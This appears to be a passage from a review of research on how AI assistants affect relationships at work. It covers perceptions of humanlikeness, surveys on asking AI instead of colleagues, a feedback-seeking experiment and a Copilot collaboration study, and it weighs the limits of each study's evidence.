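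The finding makes roles harder to measure, because a questionnaire may classify someone as a tool user when in practice she lets the AI shape her conclusions. The workshops can show that such mismatches occur, but deciding which role a message expresses takes judgement, and only one analyst examined the participants' individual chats. The participants had also answered an advertisement for workshops on human-AI relations, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

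Even people in the technology industry have no settled idea of what makes an AI humanlike. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven online discussion groups held in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, policy analysts, technical writers and communications staff. The researchers showed them examples of technologies that people sometimes call humanlike, without defining the word, and asked how far they agreed with several provocative statements.

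Participants used several competing ideas of humanlikeness and filled gaps in official guidance with what they knew from their own jobs. They saw risks to individual users, to their professions and to society. Díaz and colleagues argue that the vagueness of the term "humanlikeness" makes these risks harder to manage. They distinguish humanlike design, such as making a system express emotions, from users' anthropomorphism. Companies directly control only the design, so they can remove an agent's emojis but not a user's belief that the agent has feelings.

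The groups are useful for identifying worries but not for estimating how likely the harms are. Only four of the 30 participants worked on training AI models, and they talked mostly about chatbots, at a time when agents that join a team chat unasked were not yet ordinary products. The confusion evidently remained three years later, when one of Team Agent's users proposed a code of conduct for agents, like the one for employees, because nobody had agreed on how such an agent should behave.

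### Whether colleagues still ask each other

An AI can affect relations between colleagues without joining their chat. If a marketing employee at a railway asks a chatbot instead of the analyst how to read last month's ticket data, she saves him an interruption but misses a conversation in which he might have mentioned the football match on Thursday.

A survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers suggests that many people make this choice. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, carried it out with the Stanford Social Media Lab, and its results appeared in Harvard Business Review in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives these figures:

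| Statement | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| AI takes the place of a teammate when I need quick information | 83% |
| AI takes the place of a teammate for a routine conversation or check-in | 37% |
| I habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues | 20% |
| Teammates come to me less often because they go to AI first | 49% |

A few habitual AI users can affect many colleagues, so the last two figures can both be true. In a team of four, everybody has three teammates. If each teammate has a 20% chance of being a habitual AI user, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of them is. The exact match is a coincidence, because real teams vary in size and AI users are not spread evenly among them. People also can't be sure why their colleagues have stopped asking. The reason might be AI, remote work or a previous unhelpful answer.

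In the survey, people who more often turned to AI instead of a teammate reported lower trust and coordination in their team. Werdmuller's claim that both drop by at least 20% when people start asking AI is stronger than the evidence allows, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through the change. It therefore can't show whether the AI use or the team's problems came first. People who already distrust their colleagues have a reason to prefer a chatbot, and a badly run team might produce both distrust and a habit of solving problems alone.

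Another employee survey found a similar result. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 38% of respondents said newer workers have fewer natural opportunities to build relationships because many routine interactions no longer take place. The survey's own report cautions that this does not establish that AI weakens relationships.

An experiment can show the direction of an effect, at least for what people say they would do. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) had 248 American office workers imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each read ten short scenarios, eight in which they used AI for part of the work and two without AI. After each, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a colleague such as "Sam".

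People were less inclined to seek Sam's help when they had used AI, especially after brainstorming. Because each person rated scenarios both with and without AI, differences in character between AI users and others can't explain the result. The effect did not clearly differ between AI that did the whole task, as a service provider would, and AI that only assisted. Nor did it clearly depend on whether the AI had access to company information.

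The lower ratings may not amount to "erosion". Somebody who has just received 20 ideas from an AI has less need for Sam's, and leaving Sam alone may be considerate on a busy day. The researchers' separate measure of connection ended up with two statements, about feeling comfortable involving Sam in the task and preferring to work without Sam, and both concern one presentation rather than whether the participant and Sam get on. The participants used AI several times a week and did not distrust it, so people who are sceptical of AI might respond differently. Since participants rated scenarios with and without AI in the same session, some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

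The most practical finding is that people were more willing to ask Sam for help if they had talked to the AI in a shared workspace where colleagues could see the conversation. Sam could then read what they had already tried, which makes asking easier. In Team Agent's chats, however, a visible reply from the AI discouraged colleagues from helping, a bystander effect. Visible AI use may therefore make the person using the AI more willing to ask for help but make colleagues less likely to offer it. If so, a team that moves its AI use into a shared workspace should also make clear that a reply from the AI doesn't mean the question is resolved.

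Records of what employees did are more encouraging. *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 office workers over 13 months, while their employer introduced Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in stages. The staged introduction allows a difference-in-differences comparison. In an invented example, a department that gets Copilot in March goes from ten hours of collaboration a week to twelve, while a department still waiting for it goes from ten to eleven. The estimated effect is one hour, because the other hour would probably have come anyway. The method works only if the two departments would have changed in the same way without Copilot. Rizzo also ran an instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on something that affects whether people use AI but shouldn't affect their collaboration in any other way.

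Rizzo estimates that AI increased the time workers spent collaborating and the number of colleagues they dealt with. Those colleagues were also less likely to deal with one another. One proposed reason is that somebody has to interpret AI output, check it and persuade others to accept it. Rizzo's estimate is better evidence about behaviour than a survey or an imagined presentation, but it doesn't show whether workers welcomed the extra time. Collaboration also includes dealing with AI errors, as developers did when they spent a morning on Team Agent's mistaken comments.

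The survey and the Copilot data can both be right, because an employee may ask fewer quick questions and still spend more hours in meetings about what the AI produced. Trust can also fall while contact rises. Rizzo found that AI users devoted more of their collaboration to colleagues they already had strong ties with, even as they dealt with more people overall. The marketing employee might then spend longer with the analyst she has known for years and exchange only a few messages with the one who joined last month.
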